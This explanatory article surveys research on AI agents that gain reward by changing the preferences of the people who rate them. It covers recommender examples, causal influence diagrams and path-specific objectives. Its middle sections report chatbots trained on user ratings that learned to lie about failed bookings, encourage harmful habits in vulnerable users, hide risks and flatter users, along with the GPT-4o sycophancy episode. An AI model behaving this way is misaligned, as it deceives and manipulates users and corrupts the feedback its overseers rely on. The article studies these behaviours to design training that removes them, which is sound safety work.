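# Removing an AI agent's incentive to change the preferences of the person who judges it

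## How an agent can gain by changing the person who judges it

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's reactions. A video site counts clicks, a chatbot collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a company that trains language models pays reviewers to say which of two answers they prefer. These reactions become a score, and training adjusts the system to raise it. This works well as long as the person's standards stay fixed, but people change, partly because of the system's own output. The system can therefore raise its score either by serving the person better or by changing what they like, believe or feel so that they score it more generously. AI safety researchers have proposed several designs that remove any gain from changing the person.

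The simplest case is a recommender, the program that picks the next item on a video or news site. It is an agent, meaning that it observes a situation and chooses an action, here which item to show. Its policy is the rule that leads from situation to action. After each action, a rule called the reward function gives it a number, its reward. Suppose the reward is one for a click and zero otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Over several steps, that total is R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, where each s is a situation, each a is an action, and R is the reward function.

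The sum matters because an action that brings little reward now can lead to more later. Suppose a user clicks on three in ten cooking videos and one in ten angry political videos, but ten angry videos in a row would raise the second figure to six in ten. An agent that maximizes only the next click shows cooking videos. Over a hundred videos, showing only cooking brings about 30 clicks, while showing ten angry videos and then ninety more brings about 55. The policy that creates a taste for angry videos scores higher than the one that caters to the user's existing taste, even though nobody wrote anger into the reward function. A user with one strong taste is also easier to predict.

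Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that recommenders optimising over several steps usually take engagement at each step as the reward. They therefore score each step by the preferences the user holds at that moment. In the paper's example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates conspiracy content at first, so the first exposure scores −100. Once he has changed, each further exposure scores +100. For any run longer than two steps, the total is positive and the best policy is to expose him every time, even though Bob at the start would never have wanted to see the material.

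An agent can gain by changing the person who judges it even in a single interaction, though long runs make the effect stronger. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that a user normally reads a post before deciding whether to like it. The post can affect the user's mood in the meantime.

### Delicate state, and why a better reward does not fix it

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, introduced the term delicate state for a part of the world that is both hard to specify a reward for and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Both conditions matter. A bank balance is easy to damage on purpose, but its owner can say quite exactly what should happen to it, so a designer can write the rule down. The shape of tomorrow's clouds is hard to rank from better to worse, but no recommender can push it around. A person's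 political beliefs plausibly meet both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be hard to specify:

- No agreed ranking: there may be no ethical ordering of, say, political views, or it may be wrong to build one into a system.
- Vagueness: an ordering may exist, but designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- Unenforceability: if the state is the mechanism that computes the reward, an agent that alters it can also remove the penalty for altering it.
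- Illegality: the law may forbid the reward, as when a trading agent would profit from deliberately moving a market price.
- Deliberate omission: designers may leave the state out on purpose, much as judges may have to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

When a person's ratings determine an agent's reward, the agent can gain by changing that person's preferences. A user who has come to enjoy what a manipulative system offers will not give it a lower rating. There is also no accepted way to rank preferences, so it is hard to specify which changes the agent should be penalized for.

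An agent rewarded for clicks can gain by changing its users' preferences, because those preferences affect what they click. This is called an instrumental control incentive, meaning that influence on a variable serves as a means to reward. Leaving preferences out of the reward function does not remove the incentive, since the click reward already leaves them out. Rewarding the agent for good preferences in its users would require someone to list the good ones, and it would give the agent a reason to steer people towards that list, which is the behaviour the designer set out to prevent.

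A third version improves the judge. Scalable oversight is a family of proposals in which a helper AI advises the person on what feedback to give. The helper might point out that a plausible summary has missed the main point, or warn of attempted manipulation. Ward and colleagues grant that this may make deception harder. But the feedback still comes from the person, so the agent still gains by influencing them, and it now gains by fooling the helper too. Work on better rewards remains useful for everything a designer can specify. Farquhar and colleagues offer their approach as a complement to that work, for the parts of the world where specification fails.

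### What happened when researchers trained chatbots on user ratings

The same problem arises late in the training of language models. A developer first trains the model to predict text. People then compare or rate its answers, and the developer commonly trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those judgements. Its predictions serve as the reward for further training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid reviewers have traditionally supplied the judgements, but ratings from ordinary users are free, plentiful and commercially attractive. The model may also have a good deal of information about those users.

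Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on user ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for conversations in four settings, and a language model then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on those labels, and collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, repeating this until ratings stopped rising. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits the kind of data that companies get from users because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, not a comparison between two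 replies.

| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit that the user wants to keep up | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip or table | No mention that the booking tool, which the user cannot see, has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
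| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after the user goes ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot first changed what the user did, and that change then raised later ratings.

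A population in which everyone rewards bad advice is unrealistic, at least for therapy, so Williams and colleagues made most simulated users sensible and only a small share exploitable, down to 2 per cent. The chatbot learned to use background notes about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the exploitable users and gave the rest proper advice. In a variant with half the users exploitable, it could distinguish them by favourite colour alone. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot could only tell the groups apart by talking to the users, it still behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users, against 20 per cent with the others.

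The usual remedies had mixed results. Mixing in standard safety data helped little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, yet it improved the chatbot's scores on publicly available safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the damage. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and started nudging users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable.

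This result may not generalize far, because the users were simulated, the booking tool failed every time, and the researchers arranged for risky actions to turn out well. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm. The researchers also chose the name "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" because tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, such as a change of values. For the most part, then, the chatbot exploited weaknesses its users already had. The experiment is firm evidence that training leads a chatbot to do whatever raises its rating, but weaker evidence that the chatbot will change people's preferences to do so.

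### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A version of the problem affected the public a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

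During training, OpenAI rates a model's responses with a mixture of reward signals, and an update to GPT‑4o added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

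User approval also helped the update pass review. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and none of its pre-launch checks tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. People's approval had influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, so the review shared the training's bias.

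OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure the effect of the thumbs signal separately from the update's other changes, which included how the model used memory and newer data. The episode shows that approval rose as behaviour worsened in one widely used product, and that OpenAI's own checks missed the worse behaviour. It does not show that anyone's preferences changed.

### Do real people reward the replies that sway them?

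*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the critical one. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. So the same replies changed people's judgement and earned better scores from them. The experiment doesn't show whether the change in judgement caused the better scores or whether people simply enjoy agreement, but a training process that follows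 scores would favour the sycophantic replies either way.

People's choices partly agree with their ratings. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

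Ordinary assistants may already get most of the extra approval that sycophancy brings. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated a deliberately objective chatbot lower for respect than the most sycophantic version (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5), but neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the unmodified assistant. This may be because the unmodified assistant also leans towards the user. In the 10,022 conversations behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was more likely to raise points in favour of the option a participant already leaned towards. This bias was two to three times as large in a version made more sycophantic.

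Whether training strengthens a chatbot's habit of endorsing users' views depends on the reward model, which is learned from the ratings and used to train the chatbot. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes endorsement more common, to a first approximation, when the endorsing answers the model gave before training earn a higher average reward than its other answers. Bias in the raters can create this difference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which restates the same condition, adds that having more raters may not remove the bias, because people who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, and quality checks that look for agreement among them will then miss the error.

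The best evidence from everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over personal decisions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up to moderate or severe cases of all three kinds more often than average.

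Users who had visibly adopted a false belief still gave the conversation above-average ratings, while those who had acted on the assistant's words, and often regretted it, gave ratings well below average. People seem to give a thumbs-down only when they notice the harm. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply.

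Sharma and colleagues then tested a standard preference model, one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, they picked the answer that the model scored highest from up to 32 candidates. Choosing from more candidates did not change the rate of harmful answers much, as the covariance condition predicts when the reward gap is small. This suggests that a developer can filter out much of the bias in raw user ratings, but not that the filtered signal will discourage an agent from influencing users.

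### What the designers are after

Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to affect a person's preferences, but when training compares one action with another, a change in those preferences must add nothing to the score of either. A recommender that shows someone a good documentary will affect what they want to watch next, so a rule against every such effect would forbid recommending. An agent told to keep preferences constant would also have a reason to interfere, since it would gain by stopping people from developing new interests. Some of the effects that are allowed may be unwelcome if the person's preferences are not stable, meaning robust to influence that nobody aimed at them.

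## Finding incentives with causal influence diagrams

Farquhar and colleagues want to score actions so that changing the user's preferences adds nothing to the score. To do this, a designer first has to find the ways in which changing those preferences currently adds to it. Analysts have long used influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems, to help people make good choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict how a system will behave if training pushes it to maximise a given objective. Its diagrams are called causal influence diagrams because every arrow represents cause and effect.

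### Nodes, arrows and interventions

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for a number the agent maximises; if there are several, it maximises their sum. Every other node is a chance node, which stands for a feature of the world the agent does not choose directly. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent can see that variable when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

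For a recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The chance nodes are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts, which Everitt and colleagues call influenced opinions. The arrows run as follows:

- original opinions → model of opinions → posts shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts shown → influenced opinions
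- posts shown → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

The graph shows which variables affect which, but not the size or sign of the effects. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving each chance and utility node a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random input, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The decision node has no function until a policy supplies one. Each draw of the random inputs then fixes every value in the model, and averaging the utility over the draws gives the policy's expected utility. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected utility.

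Such a model also lets us calculate what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the functions for the others alone. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and keeps all the other functions the same. This differs from observing that X equals x. Someone who observes that a user is angry learns something about the posts the user has seen and what the user was like before. Under do(opinions = angry), the posts and the original opinions keep the values they had, and only the things that opinions affect, here the clicks, can change.

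Everitt and colleagues prove their results for diagrams with a single decision. That decision can be the choice of one post, or the choice of a policy at the outset if the whole policy counts as one decision.

### When influence on a variable pays

An agent might benefit from controlling a variable it cannot affect. A recommender would earn more clicks if it could pick its users' original opinions, but the diagram has no arrow from the posts to those opinions. Decision theorists say that such a variable has value of control. The instrumental control incentive is narrower because it also depends on what the agent can affect. Everitt and colleagues, who introduced the term, explain it by asking whether it would matter to the agent's utility if the agent could choose its influence on a variable X separately from its influence on everything else.

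A small example with invented numbers shows how to answer the question. A recommender chooses between a cooking feed, which leaves an initially calm user calm, and a political feed, which makes them angry. The table gives the expected clicks per hundred posts for each pairing of feed and mood, including the two that neither feed would produce.

| Feed | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 30 | 20 |
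| Political | 10 | 60 |

The cooking feed gets 30 clicks and the political feed gets 60, so the optimal policy is to show the political feed. Let X be the user's mood and let d be the decision to show the cooking feed instead. Then X_d is the mood the user would have had under the cooking feed, which is calm. If we keep the political feed and change only the mood, to X_d, the user clicks on 10 posts. Because the number of clicks changes from 60 to 10, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

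This calculation is called a nested counterfactual because it puts one "what if" inside another. It gives the number of clicks the actual feed would have earned if the user had been in the mood that a different feed would have produced. It also splits the political feed's lead of 30 clicks into two parts. Switching from cooking to politics while the user's mood stays calm loses 20 clicks, and the change of mood then adds 50, so the political feed wins only because of its effect on the user.

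In symbols, write U for total utility, U(X_d) for total utility when X alone takes the value X_d, and o for what the agent observes before it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π,

E_π[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

where d is some alternative decision and E_π is the average over the random inputs when the agent follows π. The condition covers every optimal policy because an agent with several equally good options might pick one that makes no use of X.

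The formula contains "not equal", with no direction, so an instrumental control incentive means only that the agent's effect on a variable matters to its score. The agent won't necessarily push the variable away from where it started. Suppose that angry users clicked on only 25 political posts. The cooking feed would then be optimal, with 30 clicks, and the user would stay calm. The incentive would still exist, because the same cooking feed would get only 20 clicks from a user in the mood that politics would have produced. The recommender would therefore gain by keeping the user calm.

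### Reading the incentive off the graph

Designers seldom have a table like the one above, but they may be able to draw the graph. Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone is enough to tell whether an incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path that follows the arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions for that graph produces the incentive.

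For the first direction of the proof, suppose that no such path exists. Then either no path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to utility. In the first case, X has the same value whatever the agent does, so X_d equals X and the swap changes nothing. In the second, the swap may change X, but no utility depends on it. In both cases the two expectations are equal, whatever functions the model contains.

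Now suppose there is a path from the decision through X to utility. It is enough to find one model in which the incentive appears, and a simple one works. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other node is 0. Utility then equals the agent's choice, so the only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the agent had chosen 0, X would have been 0. Setting X to 0 while the agent still chooses 1 lowers utility to 0, so the incentive exists in this model.

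In the recommender's graph, influenced opinions and clicks both meet the condition. The designers want the incentive on clicks, because without it the agent would have no reason to show people things they like. The criterion identifies variables the agent might use as means, but a person still has to decide which ones it should not use.

The proof lets a designer rule out an incentive when no path runs through the variable, without knowing how strong any of the effects are, but a path through the variable shows only that an incentive is possible. In the invented example, the recommender would have no incentive to influence the user's mood if the user clicked on 30 cooking posts and 10 political ones in either mood, although the graph would look the same. Nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a graph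 can't be used to compare the strength of two incentives, and that diagrams of this kind are hard to use for causal relationships that change over time.

A finding that the agent has no incentive is also only as reliable as the arrows in the diagram. A designer who thinks that a single post cannot affect anyone's opinions might leave out the arrow from posts to opinions, and the criterion would then find no incentive. Everitt and colleagues reply that the structure often follows from the designer's own choices, such as the objective and the information the agent receives. This holds for the arrow into the decision and for what counts as utility, but less so for the arrow from posts to opinions, which matters most here, because whether posts change opinions is an empirical question about people.

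When a system makes many decisions, its incentive at one step can depend on what it does at the others. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for opening a lock with two dials, which opens only when both are at 9. The agent gains from controlling the second dial only if the first is at 9. A designer can still use the criterion to rule out incentives by redrawing every decision except one as a chance node and looking for a path from the remaining decision. If there is no path, no policy at the other steps can create the incentive.

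*MONA* (2025), which proposes a short-horizon training method, applies the criterion to ordinary reinforcement learning. It concludes that when an ordinary agent chooses an action, the agent has a control incentive over every state and every reward from that step to the end of the run. Strictly, the criterion shows only that the diagram admits these incentives. For a recommender, the later states include everything the user will come to believe or enjoy. The example of Bob and the conspiracy videos is based on this graph.

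### Incentive and intention

An incentive is a feature of the task that a designer sets. People who worry about manipulation often also ask whether a system acted in order to influence someone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that fits the same diagrams. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it.

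Ward and colleagues give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a woman's car in the fire. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money had been certain to arrive anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway. In the diagram, the money lies on the path from his decision to his utility, while the car is on a side branch that does not lead to his utility. Ward and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and that for any graph with such a path there is some model in which the agent does intend the outcome. The criterion is the same as for an instrumental control incentive. Neither concept covers side effects like the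 burnt car, which fall under the broader category of impact incentives.

Ward and colleagues judge an agent's intentions, unlike its incentives, by its beliefs. They borrow an example from the philosophical literature in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead, but he does not intend this death because he believes the pedestrian is someone else. Judging a recommender's intentions would likewise require knowing whether its internal model includes the link between posts and opinions, whereas the real causal structure is enough to judge its incentives.

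The definition builds on an earlier one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and fixes two faults in it. Ward and colleagues illustrate the faults with a recommender that scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It can match the user's taste, which is equally likely to be comedy or drama, or it can show addictive content that everyone watches. Both policies are optimal. Now suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot cause this, but it scores very well when it happens. Under the earlier definition, a recommender that shows addictive content intends viewing only when users have fallen asleep, since that is the best outcome available. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite, more sensible answer that the recommender intends the viewing its choice of content causes.

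An agent can have an incentive to influence something without intending to, even though incentive and intention share a graphical criterion. In the invented example, the recommender shows the political feed and gets 60 clicks. The test for whether it intended to make the user angry is to guarantee that the cooking feed would make the user angry too. The cooking feed would then get 20 clicks, which is fewer than 60, so the anger fails the test on its own. It also can't be part of a larger set of intended outcomes, because the definition allows only sets with nothing superfluous, and guaranteeing the 60 clicks is enough without the anger. If angry users also clicked on 60 cooking posts, the anger would count as intended. The incentive on the user's mood is present in both versions. A designer who looked only for intention could miss cases where changing the user benefits the agent only in combination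 with the content that causes the change.

Few people can inspect what a trained system believes, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test of intention, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the system acts optimally under every such change and alters its policy only for a strict gain. They apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained only on normal levels ran past a coin placed directly in front of it and continued to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

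The results are harder to trust with language models. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get that help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused to translate them when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model intended the user to learn how to make C-4. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the explosive. If so, the researchers had changed more than the outcome they meant to fix. A test of whether a chatbot intends to change its user's views would face the same problem.

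### One system, two diagrams

The method's most serious weakness is that its answer can depend on which part of a system the designer treats as the agent. One example is a system that uses Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The system learns a function q(s, d), which estimates the reward from taking action d in situation s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it acts once. It chooses d, the situation changes from s to s′, and it receives a reward that depends on s′.

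One designer treats the whole learner as the agent and the reward as its utility. The path from d to the reward runs through s′, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on s′, as expected. Another designer treats only the part of the program that picks d as the agent. That part maximises q(s, d), which depends only on s and d. No path from d to q(s, d) runs through s′, so the criterion rules out an incentive on s′, and changes to s′ look like a side effect. Drawing q as a second decision node, with accurate prediction of the reward as its goal, does not fix this.

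The two designers are describing the same machine. The estimates in q came from past rewards, which depended on s′, so the system may choose its actions for their effects on s′ under either description. For a recommender, s′ includes the user's mood. The estimate for the political feed would be 60 because political posts make people angry and angry people click on them. An engineer could still say truthfully that the part that selects posts only looks up a stored estimate, and that nothing the user feels afterwards can alter it. So a proof that a system has no control incentive depends on how someone has drawn the agent.

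### Can experiments settle which diagram is right?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the designer's judgement with experiments. They define a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. Their example is a mouse that moves left or right on a strip of three squares and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, so the mouse finds it 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will change direction. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

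To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a mechanism that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and observes which others respond. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in other mechanisms but stops responding once the variable no longer affects anything downstream. A variable is a utility if the agent still responds to changes in the variable's mechanism after the experimenter removes all of the variable's effects. The mouse's position is not a utility, because the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer determines whether it gets the cheese.

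In Q-learning, a finished q function does not react if someone changes how s′ leads to reward, but a system that is trained again does. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the agent is generally the training process, not the frozen policy it produces, just as a thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers. On that view, the diagram with s′ on the path is the right one for Q-learning.

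The procedure is guaranteed to find the correct diagram only under strong assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agent must be able to learn about these changes. For a recommender, this would mean changing how people's opinions respond to posts and then retraining the system, which is feasible in a simulation but not with a live audience.

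The results also depend on whether the experimenter labels variables as mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the mouse problem in two ways with the same causal content, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms marked. The paper instead proposes a score for how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it maximises a certain utility. A mouse with two options scores 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does. The score is zero if the system cannot affect the utility, which agrees with the graphical criterion.

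The score can also be computed without knowing which utility function the system might be maximising. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but does not know in which direction. That person could in principle search over all utility functions that depend on those preferences, though MacDermott and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge, and the score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment, which for a recommender means running them on people, and it may be intractable for large systems. The score will also be misleadingly low if a system aims at something that nobody thought to measure, so a low score does not rule out that the system is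 pursuing a goal.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no method will remove this dependence. To call something an agent, they say, one has to decide where its boundary lies, which variables count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. The system itself does not determine any of these choices. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That is a problem for anyone who wants a theory of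 agency, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The Q-learning case is a concrete instance of what Abel and colleagues describe.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates a different part of the task, which is placing the utility nodes. Given a causal graph and a value function, its algorithm adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows into the node from that variable and from its direct effects. This could prevent some mistakes in drawing the diagram, but the designer must already have the causal graph and the value function, and finding these is the hard part for a trained system.

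A designer who wants to remove an incentive can still choose a boundary without settling what an agent is. The recommender's tendency to make users angry comes from the click signal used in training, so the diagram has to include the training process and its reward. A diagram of the finished policy alone would leave out the step where training rewarded changing the user, which is also the step the designer can alter.

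## Path-specific objectives

Causal influence diagrams can show that a recommender would score higher by changing a user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues remove that gain in training by scoring each action as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have under some other, harmless action. Their method uses a statistical technique that splits a cause's effect into the parts that travel along different paths.

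### Splitting an effect by route

A contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, by producing a chemical in the blood. It also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes a path-specific effect as roughly how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the change travelled by one route only.

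The usual way to isolate a route is to hold the variables on the other routes constant. For example, a researcher can isolate the effect through the blood chemical by comparing women on and off the pill, none of whom are pregnant. This method does not work for the effect through pregnancy if the model shows the other route as a single arrow from pill to thrombosis, because that arrow has no variable on it to hold constant. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) solved this by having each variable respond along a removed route as if the cause still had its old value, called the reference value.

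Suppose that X affects Z and W, that Z affects W and Y, and that W affects Y. We want only the effect that travels along X → Z → W → Y. The model has three equations, in which each u is a random input:

z = f_Z(x, u_Z)

w = f_W(z, x, u_W)

y = f_Y(z, w, u_Y)

Let x* be the reference value of X, and let z* = f_Z(x*, u_Z) be the value Z would have under it. Putting x* in place of x in the equation for W removes the arrow X → W, and putting z* in place of z in the equation for Y removes the arrow Z → Y. If X now changes from x* to x, the outcome is

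y = f_Y(z*, f_W(f_Z(x, u_Z), x*, u_W), u_Y)

The path-specific effect is this y minus the y that x* would have produced. The calculation uses two values of Z, the new one to compute W and the old one to compute Y.

The invented recommender from the discussion of control incentives has a simpler graph, in which the feed affects clicks both directly and through the user's mood. A calm user clicks on 30 cooking posts or 10 political ones, and an angry user clicks on 20 or 60. The cooking feed, which serves as the reference, leaves the user calm, while the political feed makes the user angry. Switching to politics along the direct route alone has an effect of −20, as before, because the user stays calm. The effect through mood alone is −10, because an angry user shown the cooking feed clicks on 20 posts instead of 30. Both effects are negative, yet the whole switch raises clicks by 30.

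The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total because political posts do well only with angry users. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the opposite change. Here the opposite change, from politics to cooking through mood alone, reduces clicks from 60 to 10, an effect of −50. The total effect is therefore −20 − (−50) = 30. The direct and indirect effects add up only when the model is linear, meaning that every effect is proportional to its cause. Otherwise the size of the effect through the user's mood depends on the reference action, so a designer who wants to exclude that effect has to specify the reference action.

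### Scoring an action with the delicate state held at its default

Farquhar and colleagues divide each situation into the delicate state Z and the robust state S, which is everything else. For a recommender, Z might be the user's preferences, and S might include how often the user visits. At each step the action, Z and S all affect the next Z and the next S, and the reward can depend on any of them.

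The path-specific objective removes every arrow into Z from the agent's action, and also every arrow into Z from S, from the current step onwards. Without the second cut the agent could still change preferences in two moves, for instance by getting the user to visit more often and letting the extra visits do the rest. The arrows out of Z stay, so preferences continue to affect clicks. Let ā be the default action, the reference against which the objective measures everything else. The score of an action a is then

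score(a) = E_{π,a}[U(Z_ā)]

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the designer assumes the agent will follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action ā. Strictly, the path-specific effect also subtracts the total reward under ā, but that term is the same for every action a, so it doesn't change which action maximizes the objective.

The graphical criterion allows an incentive to influence Z only if a path runs from the decision through Z to a utility node. The altered diagram has no path from the decision to Z, however strong the decision's real-world effects on Z are, so no incentive remains. The altered diagram is the right one for judging the agent's incentives because an agent that is optimal for the path-specific score in the real environment is also an ordinary optimal agent in the altered one. The definition of the incentive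 gives the same result, because Z has the same value under every decision in the altered model.

This proof holds for any default, including a bad one. With the cooking feed as the default, the hypothetical recommender treats the user as calm, so cooking scores 30, politics scores 10, and it shows cooking. With the political feed as the default, it treats the user as angry, so cooking scores 20, politics scores 60, and it shows politics. This makes the user angry, even though the recommender has no incentive to make them angry. The designer has to find a default whose effects on the user are acceptable.

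### The procedure, and three ways to set the delicate state

In training, the method comes down to four steps.

1. Choose the variables that count as delicate.
2. Choose a default action and a policy for the steps after it.
3. Forecast the delicate state under that default. The forecast must not depend on the action being scored or on anything that action affects, because that would reopen the route. It also must not depend on the policy in training, because the standard proofs that training converges assume a fixed target.
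4. Simulate the action with the forecast in place of the real delicate state, add up the rewards, and train on the total.

At the next decision the procedure starts again from the state the world is really in.

The third step is the hard one, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to do it.

| Method | How the delicate state evolves in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | As it would if a trusted policy ran the system | A simulator good enough to show what would have happened |
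| Rule for natural drift | By a rule for how the state changes by itself | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
| Fixed value | It stays as it is now | A record of the current state, and little expected change |

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" considers the baseline policy the most principled choice and the other two methods heuristics. If the designer forecasts the delicate state from the action being scored and the agent's own policy, the result is the ordinary objective, and the agent still has an incentive to change that state. Some earlier safety proposals are special cases of these methods. One freezes a model of the user's preferences and scores against it, which is the fixed-value method. Another scores by the reward function that would have existed if the agent had not acted, which uses a baseline policy.

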